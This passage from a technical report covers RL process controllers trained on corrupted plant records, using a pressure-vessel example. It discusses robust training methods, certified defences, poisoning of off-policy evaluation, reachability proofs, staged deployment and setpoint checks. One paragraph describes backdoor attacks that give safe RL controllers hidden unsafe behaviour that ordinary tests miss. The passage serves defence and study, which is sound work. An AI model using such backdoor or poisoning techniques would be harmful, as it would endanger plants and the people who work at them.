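The balance test does not contradict the first limit because it relies on a known measurement structure. The matrix A comes from the pipework, not from the file. An engineer who knows that two gauges are on the same vessel has a simple form of this knowledge. Shinohara and colleagues point out that, when the measurement structure is known, enough redundancy can make it possible to detect an attack and identify the altered channels. But an attacker who can rewrite every meter in a balance can still keep the totals consistent.

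Engineers could use the frozen reference data from their retraining checks as a known clean interval, if it is long enough for them to learn how the readings relate to each other.

The owner can find corrupted records before training if trusted live measurements are available and the protected outputs reveal the plant's full state. Every unprotected reading is then a fixed weighted sum of recent inputs and protected readings. The owner can learn the weights from live data, apply them to the old protected records, and calculate what the unprotected records should have been. Any difference between the calculated and recorded values is the alteration. Secure DeePC, a controller proposed by Shinohara and colleagues, repairs its own training data this way. The recovery is exact only without noise, and the plant's inputs must vary enough during the live period.

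On a nonlinear plant, the live data must also come from conditions where the archive is wrong. The vessel's archive is correct at feed rates up to 90 t/h, so live readings below that rate would match it. The mismatch appears only when someone runs the vessel at a higher rate.

### Which instruments to protect first

Few owners can afford to protect every channel equally. Shinohara and colleagues conclude from their third limit that records of every output with a hard safety constraint should be kept in protected storage. For the vessel, this means the pressure record. A product-quality record can be protected later if a wrong value would lead only to a rejected batch.

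The recorded inputs (valve positions, feed rates and the setpoints in force at the time) come next. All three limits assume that these inputs are genuine, so an owner who leaves them open to alteration is in a worse position than the theorems describe. After that, the best candidates are the few outputs from which engineers can work out the plant's full state, since these can be used to check or reconstruct other records.

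Protected storage can still hold wrong readings from a faulty gauge, so the vessel also needs a pressure gauge calibrated up to at least the 13 bar trip and a second gauge on a separate tap. The records from above 90 t/h need the closest inspection because they determine the feed target.

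## Can training be made to tolerate corrupted records?

No check of an archive finds every false record, so researchers have also designed training methods that limit the harm from those that remain. These methods help most when the false records are a minority and disagree with the correct ones. If a gauge read low for the whole recording, neither condition holds.

### A loss that no method can avoid

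Most of the theory uses a model called ε-contamination. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it for a file of N correct records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An adversary inspects the file and replaces up to εN records with anything. The learner receives the altered file without knowing which records are false. A guarantee that holds for the worst replacement also covers accidental faults that affect no more than a fraction ε of the records.

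Zhang and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. In the worst case, every learning method falls short of the best policy's total reward by an amount of the order of

d H ε

where d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and H is the number of steps in a run. This holds even if the adversary changes only rewards.

The factor d arises because an adversary can concentrate its changes on one part of the archive. Suppose a controller can choose among 20 combinations of feed and temperature, and each supplies 5% of the archive. An adversary who may change 1% of the archive can alter 20% of the records for one combination. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can raise that combination's average by 0.2. If another combination's average lies halfway between the true and inflated figures, the learner can't tell which combination is better. Whether it assumes the high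 average is real or inflated, it will lose 0.1 per step if it is wrong. With 100 equally recorded combinations, the same 1% could replace every record of one of them.

The vessel has the same weakness because the 5% of records from above 90 t/h determine its feed target. A method that relies on most records being correct fails in that range once more than half of those records are wrong, which is only about 2.5% of the archive.

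Adding records to an archive reduces the harm from a fixed number of false records, but not from a fixed share of them. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound in which the loss from corruption is proportional to ζ/n, where ζ is the total corruption and n is the number of records. If a gauge fails for one month and a technician then repairs it, ζ stops growing and new records reduce this loss. If 1% of all records are false, ζ grows with n and the loss does not shrink.

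The learner may also need to know ε. When the data cover only some conditions, the method of Zhang and colleagues subtracts a penalty that depends on ε from the estimated reward of poorly recorded actions. They proved that no method can avoid this need to know ε. Suppose 5% of the records come from setting A, with an average reward of 1.0, and the rest come from setting B, with an average of 0.5. A is better if the records are correct, but if up to 5% of them may be false, every record from A may be false and A's true reward may be zero. A learner that reliably finds the best policy from correct data has to pick A, so it loses 0.5 per step if A's true reward is zero. Plant owners rarely know ε and would have to estimate it from evidence such as calibration histories.

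Plants can also have thousands of tags, so a guarantee that allows a loss proportional to d is useless. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies data with more features than recorded runs, where only s of the features affect the reward or the next state. It proves upper limits on the loss that depend on s instead of d, provided that the data cover what the best policy would do. With enough data, the limit is proportional to √ε with a regression method too slow for practical use, and to the fourth root of ε with a faster one, though even the faster version contains another step with no known efficient solution. Cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% would lower the √ε limit tenfold but the fourth-root limit only about threefold. Both limits also contain a factor of H³, which is 1,000 for a run of ten steps. The largest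 possible loss in such a run is 10, so the theory describes how the loss scales but can't supply a figure for a plant.

### Reducing the influence of doubtful records

A robust loss limits how far a single record can pull the model. Ordinary regression squares each error, so one wild reading can outweigh many good ones. The Huber loss squares an error x only when it is small:

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ,  and |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

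With the Huber loss, a record's influence on the model stops growing once its error exceeds a threshold δ. If nine readings at 97 t/h give the true pressure of 11.7 bar and one gives 5.7, the average is 11.1 bar, but the Huber estimate with δ = 0.1 bar is 11.69. If the gauge instead reads 0.4 bar low in all ten records, both methods return 11.3 bar.

In reinforcement learning, the model's training target is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so a false next state can make the target wildly wrong. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes RIQL, a variant of implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL was the learner whose performance fell least in the poisoning experiments of Qiu and colleagues. RIQL applies the Huber loss to the target, rescales the measurements, and takes a chosen quantile of several value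 estimates instead of relying on one.

Ye and colleagues developed another approach, which trains an ensemble of models on the same records from different starting points. It gives a record less weight if the models' estimates for it differ a lot. This relies on the models agreeing where many consistent records support them and disagreeing where a record contradicts its neighbours. Xu and Chen (2025) caution in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that false records do not always cause disagreement. A biased gauge produces consistent records, which the models will agree on. The models may also disagree about correct records from rare conditions, so the method could discount the few good readings near a limit.

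Xu and Chen changed how the learner searches for its parameters, without trying to identify false records. They suspect that corrupted data create narrow valleys in the loss, where a slight change in the parameters makes the fit much worse. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters θ that still fit well after the worst small change e:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + e) with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

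At each training step, the program moves the parameters a distance ρ, the search radius, in the direction that increases the loss L fastest. It then calculates the slope of the loss there and uses it to update the original parameters. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The method has no obvious effect on a constant gauge error, because a vessel model fitted to pressure readings that are all 0.4 bar too low is just as smooth as the correct model.

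### Tests with 30% of the records corrupted

Xu and Chen tested their method on three simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. They corrupted 30% of the records, either at random or in ways chosen to do harm. In half of the tests they changed only the observations, and in the other half they also changed actions and rewards. The table gives average scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

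| Learner | Random, standard training | Random, sharpness-aware | Harmful, standard training | Harmful, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

The gains were consistent only for IQL, although the paper describes them as consistent. RIQL scored lower with the new method in four of its 12 tests. Nearly half of IQL's gain under harmful corruption came from one test, in which the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28 over three training runs. The best radius ρ ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 across robots, and a plant owner without a trustworthy simulator would struggle to choose it.

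A study by He and colleagues tested learners that train on old records and then continue learning in operation. The researchers corrupted a random 30% of the old records, and later gave each new run a 50% chance of being corrupted. The corruption affected only training, because the errors entered only when the system stored the data. Each random error shifted a variable by at most one standard deviation in either direction.

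RPEX, a method developed by He and colleagues, freezes the policy learned from old records and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and RPEX usually picks the one with the higher estimated value. It also makes an action much less likely if its estimated value is below average and the policy rarely proposes it. They found that corrupted data leave a policy with small probabilities of taking many bad actions. These probabilities matter little if the controller always takes its most probable action, but they do harm while it is exploring.

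The next table averages their results over the three robots, according to which part of the records was false.

| False part of the record | IQL, old records only | RIQL, old records only | RIQL after further learning | RPEX (with RIQL) after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 35.3 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 42.0 |
| Action | 67.0 | 68.4 | 64.8 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 58.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 91.6 |
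| Next state | 17.6 | 55.5 | 62.3 | 63.9 |

RIQL's largest advantage over IQL is with false next states, which the Huber loss addresses. RPEX raised the overall average from 58.4 to 75.2, but almost none of the improvement came from tests with false observations. In those tests, ordinary further learning halved RIQL's score, and RPEX only prevented most of that drop. False observations most closely resemble faulty instruments, so the overall average overstates the results to expect in a plant. The errors in these tests were also random, unlike a constant gauge bias.

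*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tested a higher rate of disturbance, replacing 20–40% of the actions in two simulated tasks with random ones. Its method scored best at every level on one task, but on the other an older method did better until the share of random actions reached 40%. These tests changed the rule for collecting data, so the records may accurately describe erratic behaviour rather than be false.

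### Guarantees from voting and from noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that corruption up to a stated amount can't change the result beyond a stated limit. The simplest version splits the archive into separate parts, trains a sub-policy on each, and lets the sub-policies vote on every action. Since each record belongs to only one part, k bad records can affect at most k votes. Each affected vote can move from the leading action to another, which reduces the lead by two, so the chosen action can't change if it leads by more than 2k votes.

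Suppose 50 sub-policies, each trained on a separate part of the archive, vote 35 to 15 to hold the feed rather than raise it. Each bad record can affect only one vote, so nine of them could narrow the result to 26 to 24 but couldn't reverse it, wherever they are in the archive. The owner needs an upper limit on the number of bad records but doesn't have to identify them. However, splitting the archive also leaves each sub-policy with few rare records. If the archive holds 1,000 records and 5% are from high feed, each sub-policy gets one of those on average.

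Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained guarantees by adding noise during training. Their method relies on differential privacy, a technique for preventing a trained model from revealing much about any single record. At each step, the training program limits the influence of individual records, or of whole runs, and adds random noise. Changing a few records then has only a limited effect on the probability of ending up with any particular policy. If training on the original data gives an average reward of J, training after r changes gives at least

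e^(−a) (J − bq)

where b is the largest possible reward, and a and q measure how much r changes can affect the outcome. More changes make a larger. If q is negligible and a is 0.69, the changes can cost at most half the reward.

Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies per setting on two video games, Freeway and Breakout, and a simulated robot. They could guarantee at least half the reward with up to 7.17% of the recorded runs poisoned in Freeway and 2.05% in Breakout. For COPA, a voting method from 2022, they report 0.008% and 0.0075%. These figures may not be comparable, because the new method's Freeway data contain only 976 runs, so a single run is 0.1% of them, while COPA's percentages presumably come from larger datasets. COPA's reward guarantees also apply only to shortened games, because it has to search every possible course of play.

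Comparing guaranteed actions is fairer. With settings that gave both methods about the same reward, the new method could tolerate an average of 59 poisoned runs in Freeway before an action might change, while COPA could tolerate 10. In Breakout the averages were 7.6 and 6.6, a small advantage.

The noise also lowers scores when the data are correct. At the highest noise level, one learner's score in Breakout fell from 385 to 268, and another's fell from 389 to 103. On the robot, the score fell from 96 to 83.

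The action guarantee covers only a fixed list of actions, so a plant would have to use choices such as "raise", "hold" and "lower" instead of a continuous setpoint. Even then, the guarantee means only that the controller acts as it would have without the bad records. That action may still be unsafe if the correct data include no operation near the limit, or if a false live reading gives the controller the wrong plant state.

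### Secure DeePC

Shinohara and colleagues instead designed their Secure DeePC controller to leave out doubtful records until it can rebuild them. They took this precaution because of their own impossibility results.

The controller begins with only the recorded inputs and the protected outputs. It makes small random changes to its inputs so that the live data will be varied enough to learn from. The weights it learns from those data, which link the protected readings to the unprotected ones, form the matrix F in

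y(k) = F z(k)

where y(k) holds the unprotected outputs at time k, and z(k) lists the inputs and protected outputs over the preceding T samples. After using F to rebuild the unprotected records, the controller runs ordinary DeePC with every output and every limit.

The proof keeps the earlier assumptions that the plant is linear and noise-free, the input records are genuine, the live measurements are correct, and the protected outputs reveal the full state. T must also be at least the number of state variables. A plan that respects all the limits must still exist when the controller switches to the rebuilt data, and at all times afterwards. A controller that ignored some of the limits in the first phase could have moved the plant to a point where no such plan exists.

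In the 20 pendulum trials, ordinary DeePC lost control every time, while Secure DeePC followed its targets. Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the cart's speed limit at the start, because the first phase did not enforce that limit, but it stayed within every limit after the switch.

The first phase may last much longer on a plant than in the simulation. With m inputs, it needs at most about 2(m + 1)T − 1 samples. The simulated pendulum had one input, a T of 10 and ten samples per second, so 39 samples took about four seconds. A process with ten inputs, a T of 20 and one sample every five minutes would need 439 samples, or about 37 hours. If the pressure records were unprotected, the controller would enforce no pressure limit during that time. The random changes would also have to be larger, because noise in real instruments would hide changes as small as those in the simulation, which were at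 most a fifty-thousandth of the permitted force. Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy data to future work.

### From lost reward to a physical limit

Most of these guarantees concern total reward, so a controller can meet them and still exceed a safe pressure limit. Suppose the best policy earns one unit of reward per hour and never exceeds the limit, and each hour above the limit reduces the reward by ten units. A controller guaranteed to keep 95% of the best policy's reward could still spend one hour in 200 above the limit, or about 44 hours a year.

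Raising the penalty for exceeding a pressure limit does not solve this. The theoretical bounds of Zhang and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a larger penalty makes the range of rewards 100 times as wide, the bound on lost reward also becomes 100 times as large, so it still allows about the same amount of time above the limit. A pressure limit therefore needs separate enforcement while the plant is running.

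A gauge that reads low throughout the recording is an even more basic problem for these guarantees, because ε is then 1 and every bound based on a small ε is useless. In a voting scheme, the false readings reach all 50 sub-policies, which may agree on a dangerous target.

Extra instruments can confine such an error to a minority of the records. Suppose three gauges on separate taps record the same vessel, and the controller trains on all three histories. If one gauge reads 0.4 bar low, a third of the pressure records are false instead of all of them. At a true pressure of 11.7 bar, the ordinary average is 0.13 bar too low, while the Huber estimate with δ = 0.1 is 0.05 bar too low.

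## What can be tested before the controller is connected to the plant?

None of these training methods guarantees a safe target, so engineers have to test the finished controller before it can change a setpoint. The usual test in machine learning is to keep some records out of training and measure how well the model predicts them. If those records came from the same historian as the training data, they contain the same errors, and a model that reproduces the errors gets a better score.

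In the vessel example, the archive records only half the pressure rise above 90 t/h, so the corrupted model matches the record at 97 t/h exactly. A correct model would appear to be wrong by 0.35 bar there. An engineer who compared the two on these records would therefore pick the corrupted model, which sends the vessel past its limit.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a new policy would earn, using only records made under an older one. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, describe three families of methods. Direct methods fit a model to the records and use it to calculate the new policy's reward. Importance sampling averages the rewards of the recorded runs, but gives more weight to runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of a run is

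ρ = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action a_t in state s_t, π_b is the same probability for the old policy, and Π_t multiplies the ratios for all the steps. Hybrid methods start from a direct estimate and correct it with the weighted records.

Suppose each hour of operation scores one point per t/h of feed, minus 100 points if the pressure exceeds 12.0 bar. At 104 t/h, a direct method predicts 11.7 bar and no penalty, so it estimates 104 points, compared with 97 for the correct target. The true score at 104 t/h is 4, because the real pressure is above 12.0 bar. Importance sampling gives no usable estimate because nobody ran the vessel at 104 t/h, and every record therefore has a weight of zero. The correction in a basic hybrid method is then also zero, so its estimate is the same 104 points as the direct method's.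 If the archive included records at 104 t/h with the same fault, they would show 11.7 bar, and all three methods would rate 104 t/h above the correct target.

Importance weights of zero are common in plant data. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers always take the same action in a given state, so engineers cannot use importance sampling to evaluate a new policy where it disagrees with the old one. Off-policy evaluation also assumes that the plant has not changed since the data was recorded, which may be false if equipment has aged.

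Deliberate changes to the records can distort the estimates badly. Lobo and colleagues altered 3–5% of the recorded states, with full knowledge of the data and the evaluation method. This made the estimated value of the best policy wrong by more than 340% in a medical test problem about HIV and by more than 100% in a simple driving task. The policy itself did not change, so an owner has to protect the evaluation records as carefully as the training records. The two least affected methods were both forms of importance sampling, which often can't be used with plant data.

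Choosing between controllers using old records is difficult even when the data are sound. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the simple validation score used for prediction models. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) compared saved versions of a controller for a chip factory and found that their training loss was only weakly related to their performance in a detailed simulator. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) identifies poor data coverage as a key difficulty, and coverage in plant archives is usually poorest near the operating limits.

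*Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding a small number of live trials because of the big gap between off-policy estimates and real performance. A live trial at 104 t/h would put the vessel over its limit, so engineers need other evidence before running one on a hazardous process.

### Tests that use evidence from outside the archive

Four kinds of test can provide that evidence. The table lists the result each would give in the vessel example if the missing half of the pressure rise came from training-only corruption, and if it came from persistent corruption.

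| Test | Training-only corruption | Persistent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator built from physics | Found: 104 t/h gives 12.4 bar | Found, if testers check the simulated pressure itself |
| Temporary reference gauge | Not found by comparing gauges, because the plant's gauge is accurate | Found, if the plant runs above 90 t/h during the test |
| Small step test, using the plant's gauge | Found above 90 t/h | Missed |
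| Shadow mode | Found, if operators run above 90 t/h | Missed |

A simulator adds independent evidence only if its equations and settings don't come from the suspect records. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) uses a simulated polymerisation reactor built from detailed material and energy balances. The chip-factory simulator relies on real industrial data, which can make a simulator more realistic but less independent. Even physics-based simulators often contain a few fitted values, such as heat-transfer coefficients, and engineers should fit these only to verified records.

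A physics-based simulator can also omit part of the plant that affects the result. With the downstream restriction from the earlier extrapolation example, the vessel would reach 13.1 bar at 104 t/h and trip, but a simulator that omits the restriction would still show 12.4 bar.

Testing for persistent corruption in a simulator needs extra care because simulated gauges are accurate by default. A rule that cuts the feed when the gauge reads above 12.0 bar would work in the simulator but not on the plant, where the faulty gauge doesn't show the excess pressure. Testers should repeat each run with simulated gauges that read low, stick or show only part of a pressure rise, and compare the simulated vessel's actual pressure with the limit.

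A temporary reference instrument is a recently calibrated gauge that technicians install on a separate tap for the length of the test. It would immediately expose a plant gauge that reads 0.4 bar low throughout its range. But the faulty gauge in the table is still accurate at 88 t/h, so if the plant is running at that rate during the test, both gauges will read 10.8 bar and the test will miss the fault.

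In a step test, engineers change one input by a small amount, wait for the process to settle, and compare the response with the model's prediction. If they raise the feed from 92 to 94 t/h, the true pressure rises by 0.2 bar, but the corrupted model predicts only 0.1 bar. If the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar and engineers take 100 independent readings before the step and 100 after, the measured rise has a standard error of about 0.014 bar. The gap is then about seven standard errors, large enough to detect despite the noise.

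Step tests also expose some faults other than wrong readings. Feedback can make an effect appear reversed in the archive. A step test shows the true direction because the people running it choose the change themselves, rather than making it in response to the process. They have to stop other control loops from compensating, or record what those loops did. Waiting for the pressure to settle also removes the effect of a late clock.

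A step test using the plant's own gauge would not reveal persistent corruption, because the gauge registers only 0.1 bar of the 0.2 bar rise, which matches the model. Nor would it reveal a constant error, which cancels when engineers subtract one reading from the other. Running the test with the reference gauge in place solves both problems near the present operating point. But a safe test has to stop at about 97 t/h, where the pressure reaches the edge of the margin. Good agreement up to that point supports a target of 97 t/h, but not 104 t/h.

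In shadow mode, the controller receives live readings and recommends targets, but nobody acts on them. This is a good way to find wrong units, swapped tags and stale values in the live data path, which a test on archived files may never use. It tests the targets themselves much less well, because the plant never runs at them. If operators keep the feed between 85 and 89 t/h, the model of the vessel will match the gauge throughout the trial, even if it is wrong at other feed rates.

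The recommendation of 104 t/h would still stand out from what the operators chose. But the owner bought the controller to find targets the operators had not tried, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether the controller or the operators are wrong. A list of the largest disagreements is most useful for deciding which targets to check by engineering calculation.

CISA suggests that operators pass recommendations from advisory AI systems through the plant's existing process for approving changes. It urges more caution with systems that act directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Once operators follow an advisory system's recommendations, the plant is no longer in shadow mode, and a persistent gauge error will mislead them as it did the controller.

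### Sweeping the policy

Engineers can also examine the controller's outputs without running the plant. In a policy sweep, they give the controller a grid of plant states and list every target it sets outside the limits. The grid should include states the plant has never been in and the readings a failed sensor would send.

The limits in a sweep have to come from outside the learned model. If engineers used that model to convert feed into pressure, the vessel's feed rate of 104 t/h would pass, because the predicted pressure would be 11.7 bar. The same feed rate would exceed a calculated cap of 97 t/h. A controller that sets the pressure directly is harder to check this way, because a sweep can't show that the gauge reads low.

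Sweeps become impractical as the number of variables grows. Three variables with 20 values each give 8,000 states to test. Ten variables give about 10 trillion, which would take roughly four months to test at a million states per second. A coarser grid is quicker but can miss a small region of bad targets between its points.

Checking sequences of decisions is harder still, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 possibilities at each step, for example, there are 100 two-step sequences and 10 billion ten-step sequences. *RampoNN* (2025) searched for limit violations in models of a water tank and a car engine. An unguided search could not keep up with the growth in sequences. RampoNN did better by first using a form of reachability analysis to calculate bounds that ruled out large groups of them.

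### Proofs about neural controllers

Reachability analysis works with whole sets of states instead of single points. As *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains, the calculation can run forward from a set of starting states or backward from a set of target states, such as those beyond a limit. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the software calculates an enclosure, a simpler set that certainly contains the true one. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write each step as

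R_{k+1} = q_k(R_k) ⊕ E_k

R_k is the enclosure after k steps, q_k is a polynomial that approximates the controller and plant together, and E_k contains every possible error of that approximation. The symbol ⊕ means adding each member of one set to each member of the other.

If every enclosure stays inside the limits, so does every path of the model from the chosen starting states. No finite number of simulations can establish that. If an enclosure crosses a limit, the test is inconclusive, because either the controller is unsafe or the enclosure is too large.

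Enclosures can grow even when the controller works well. Suppose a controller halves any deviation at each step, so a deviation of up to 1 shrinks to at most about 0.03 after five steps. Software that treats the deviation and its correction as unrelated gives a bound of 1.5 after one step and 7.6 after five. Better tools track how the correction depends on the deviation. The choice of polynomial also affects the enclosure's width. On one test function, Xie and Alanwar found that the usual Taylor polynomial gave an enclosure 30 million times too wide, while a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree gave one only 1.3 times too wide.

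The simplest useful proof covers one decision and needs no plant model. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calculates bounds on a controller's outputs over a range of inputs. One example has 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs. The calculation took about 378 seconds for the largest network in the timing tests, which had 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons. For the vessel, a proof that the feed target never exceeds 97 t/h would check the same limit as a policy sweep, but would also cover the inputs between grid points. Any software that rescales the network's output afterwards would need a separate check.

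Proofs about repeated interaction between a controller and a plant are more demanding. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives results from three of the tools.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
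|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 12 states | Proven in 33 s | Proven in 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proven in 412 s | Proven in 135 s | Not proven |
| Robot navigation, training for robustness | Proven in 2.3 s | Proven in 22 s | Proven in 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 4 states | Unknown | No result reported | Unknown |

The quadrotor proof covers 50 control decisions in five seconds of flight. A supervisory controller that acts every five minutes would take about four hours to make as many. The docking problem remains unsolved even though it has just four states, because its safety limit is nonlinear. Training the navigation controller for robustness made it far easier to verify, which suggests that owners who want a proof should ask for one before training begins.

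Enclosures can be calculated for much larger systems in some cases. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, calculated them for six linked quadrotors with 72 states in about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor. They also used learned models for planning, and state that the guarantees for those plans hold only for the learned model. For the vessel, a flawless proof based on the corrupted model would give a pressure of 11.7 bar at 104 t/h. Shen and Chou suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error, but bounds calibrated on the same faulty records would be too small.

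### Behaviour that tests don't find

Jiang, Liu and Kong show in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems* that someone who can tamper with training can give even a safe reinforcement-learning controller hidden unsafe behaviour that ordinary tests do not trigger. Passing a simulator trial, a sweep and months in shadow mode therefore can't establish that a controller is safe in every state. A proof covering every input the controller could receive would be stronger evidence, but few industrial controllers are small enough for one. The plant needs run-time protection that limits what any target can do, whatever caused the controller to output it, and good test results do not justify relaxing that protection.

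### Releasing the controller in stages

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published joint guidance that recommends introducing AI in stages. Operators begin on infrastructure built for testing, where simple, low-fidelity trials allow quick changes. They then move to realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, which connects real control equipment to a simulated process. They should move the controller into production only after enough testing on these systems, and the agencies describe that move as a further stage of testing.

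Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal delays, scaling mistakes and lost connections that software-only tests would miss. CISA also asks for a failsafe that returns an AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Engineers can test it safely in this setup by cutting the controller's connection or freezing one of its inputs and checking whether the older controls take over smoothly.

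The guidance does not define how much testing is enough, so each owner has to set the conditions for moving to the next stage. For the vessel, it would be reasonable to require a physics-based simulation and a policy sweep before hardware testing. Shadow mode and step tests with a reference gauge would then follow before the controller may write a setpoint. The controller's first permitted range should end at the highest feed that the step tests covered.

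## Which constraints stop a wrong target from being applied?

A permitted range protects a plant only if something other than the learned controller enforces it. Engineers can place a program between the controller and the local loops to check each proposed setpoint, then pass, change or reject it. The simplest programs compare the setpoint with fixed limits. Safety filters predict how the plant would respond and intervene if the predicted response would cross a limit. Either kind can fail if its limits or predictions are based on the same corrupted records the controller was trained on.

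### Simple checks between controller and plant

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey of industrial organisations, recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment specifications, as control systems already do with values that operators type in. According to Help Net Security, he suggests rejecting values outside equipment limits, capping how fast values can change, flagging values outside the normal operating range, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes.

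All four constraints are easy to implement, but none is certain to stop the bad target in the vessel example. Suppose operators have kept the feed between 85 and 90 t/h, and the corrupted controller now sets a target of 104 t/h. If the feed pump is rated for 120 t/h, the target passes a check against the pump's specification. The check has to use the lowest feed at which any piece of equipment, including the vessel downstream, reaches its limit.

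A rate cap of 1 t/h per hour turns the jump from 90 to 104 t/h into a 14-hour climb. This avoids a sudden upset and gives staff longer to notice a problem, but the feed still reaches 104 t/h. The normal-range flag would go off at both 104 t/h and the correct target of 97 t/h, leaving a reviewer to decide. A reviewer who sees only the controller's predicted pressure of 11.7 bar has no reason to refuse. Sign-off works much better if the screen also shows the design calculation's pressure of 12.4 bar.

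When a setpoint fails a check, the program can reject it and keep the old one, or clamp it to the nearest permitted value. Clamping keeps the controller in service but can hide a fault. With a cap of 98 t/h, setpoints of 104 and 400 are both clamped to 98, although a controller that outputs 400 has obviously broken down. The program should therefore log the unclamped value.

Clamping guarantees that the clamped number stays within its limits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) gives an example from power systems, where software holds voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value by construction. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a similar rule used in homes, where a fixed layer blocked every thermostat setpoint below 17 °C, whatever the learned policy chose. According to the paper,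 this rule kept the house from dropping to unsafe temperatures, but it limits only the setpoint. The rooms could still fall below 17 °C if the heater broke or the thermostat read 3 °C high.

The HVAC review argues that owners must state the permitted range in the same terms as the guarantee they claim. A clamp that keeps the feed below 98 t/h guarantees that the pressure stays below 12.0 bar only if the calculation linking feed to pressure is right.

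### Google's two layers

Google's data-centre cooling system combined fixed checks with predictions. It estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It then checked its chosen actions against safety constraints that the data-centre operators had defined. The local control system checked the actions it received from the cloud software again, against its own constraints. Gamble and Gao call this two-layer verification.

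The system had six safety mechanisms besides the two layers: continuous monitoring for violations, constant communication between cloud and site, automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation, smooth transfers during a failover, the older control rules as a backup, and a human override. Most of these help after something has gone wrong, whereas the two layers act before a setpoint reaches the equipment.

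A second layer is most useful when its limits come from a different source. If the local system held only a copy of the cloud's list, it would catch a garbled message or a software fault in the cloud, but not a mistake in the list. Google's account doesn't explain how the two lists differed.

The later trials with Trane, which *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes, show more clearly what such checks can promise. The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its own actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. It could guarantee the 59 because it chose the actions. It could meet the other 24 only if its predictions were correct. Ten neural networks predicted each constrained reading, and the software kept an action only if

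μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and u the limit. The trials used α = 1, so an action needed more room whenever the networks disagreed.

Disagreement between networks does little to expose consistent false readings, as in the training methods that rely on an ensemble. In the vessel at 100 t/h, the true pressure is 12.0 bar, but networks trained on the corrupted archive would predict about 11.5. With u set at 11.7, their predictions would need a standard deviation of 0.2 bar to stop the controller there. The networks might disagree that much beyond the range of the archive, but probably not within it.

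In one of the trials, the controller met the sensor constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules it replaced. That rate is tolerable for comfort in a building, but not for a pressure limit. The building's control system also ran its own safety checks and could modify an action before passing it on. If the constraints left no permitted action, control returned to the conventional rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the evidence consists of two live experiments, not a broad rollout.

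### Moving the setpoint part of the way

A reference governor is an add-on that leaves the existing control loop alone and adjusts only the setpoint it receives. It moves the setpoint towards the controller's choice, but only as far as the predictions stay within limits:

v_t = v_{t−1} + κ(r_t − v_{t−1})

Here r_t is the setpoint the controller requests, v_{t−1} is the current setpoint, and v_t is the new one. At each step, the governor picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the predicted outputs stay within all limits if v_t is held constant from then on. At κ = 0 the governor keeps the old setpoint, and at κ = 1 it applies the requested one.

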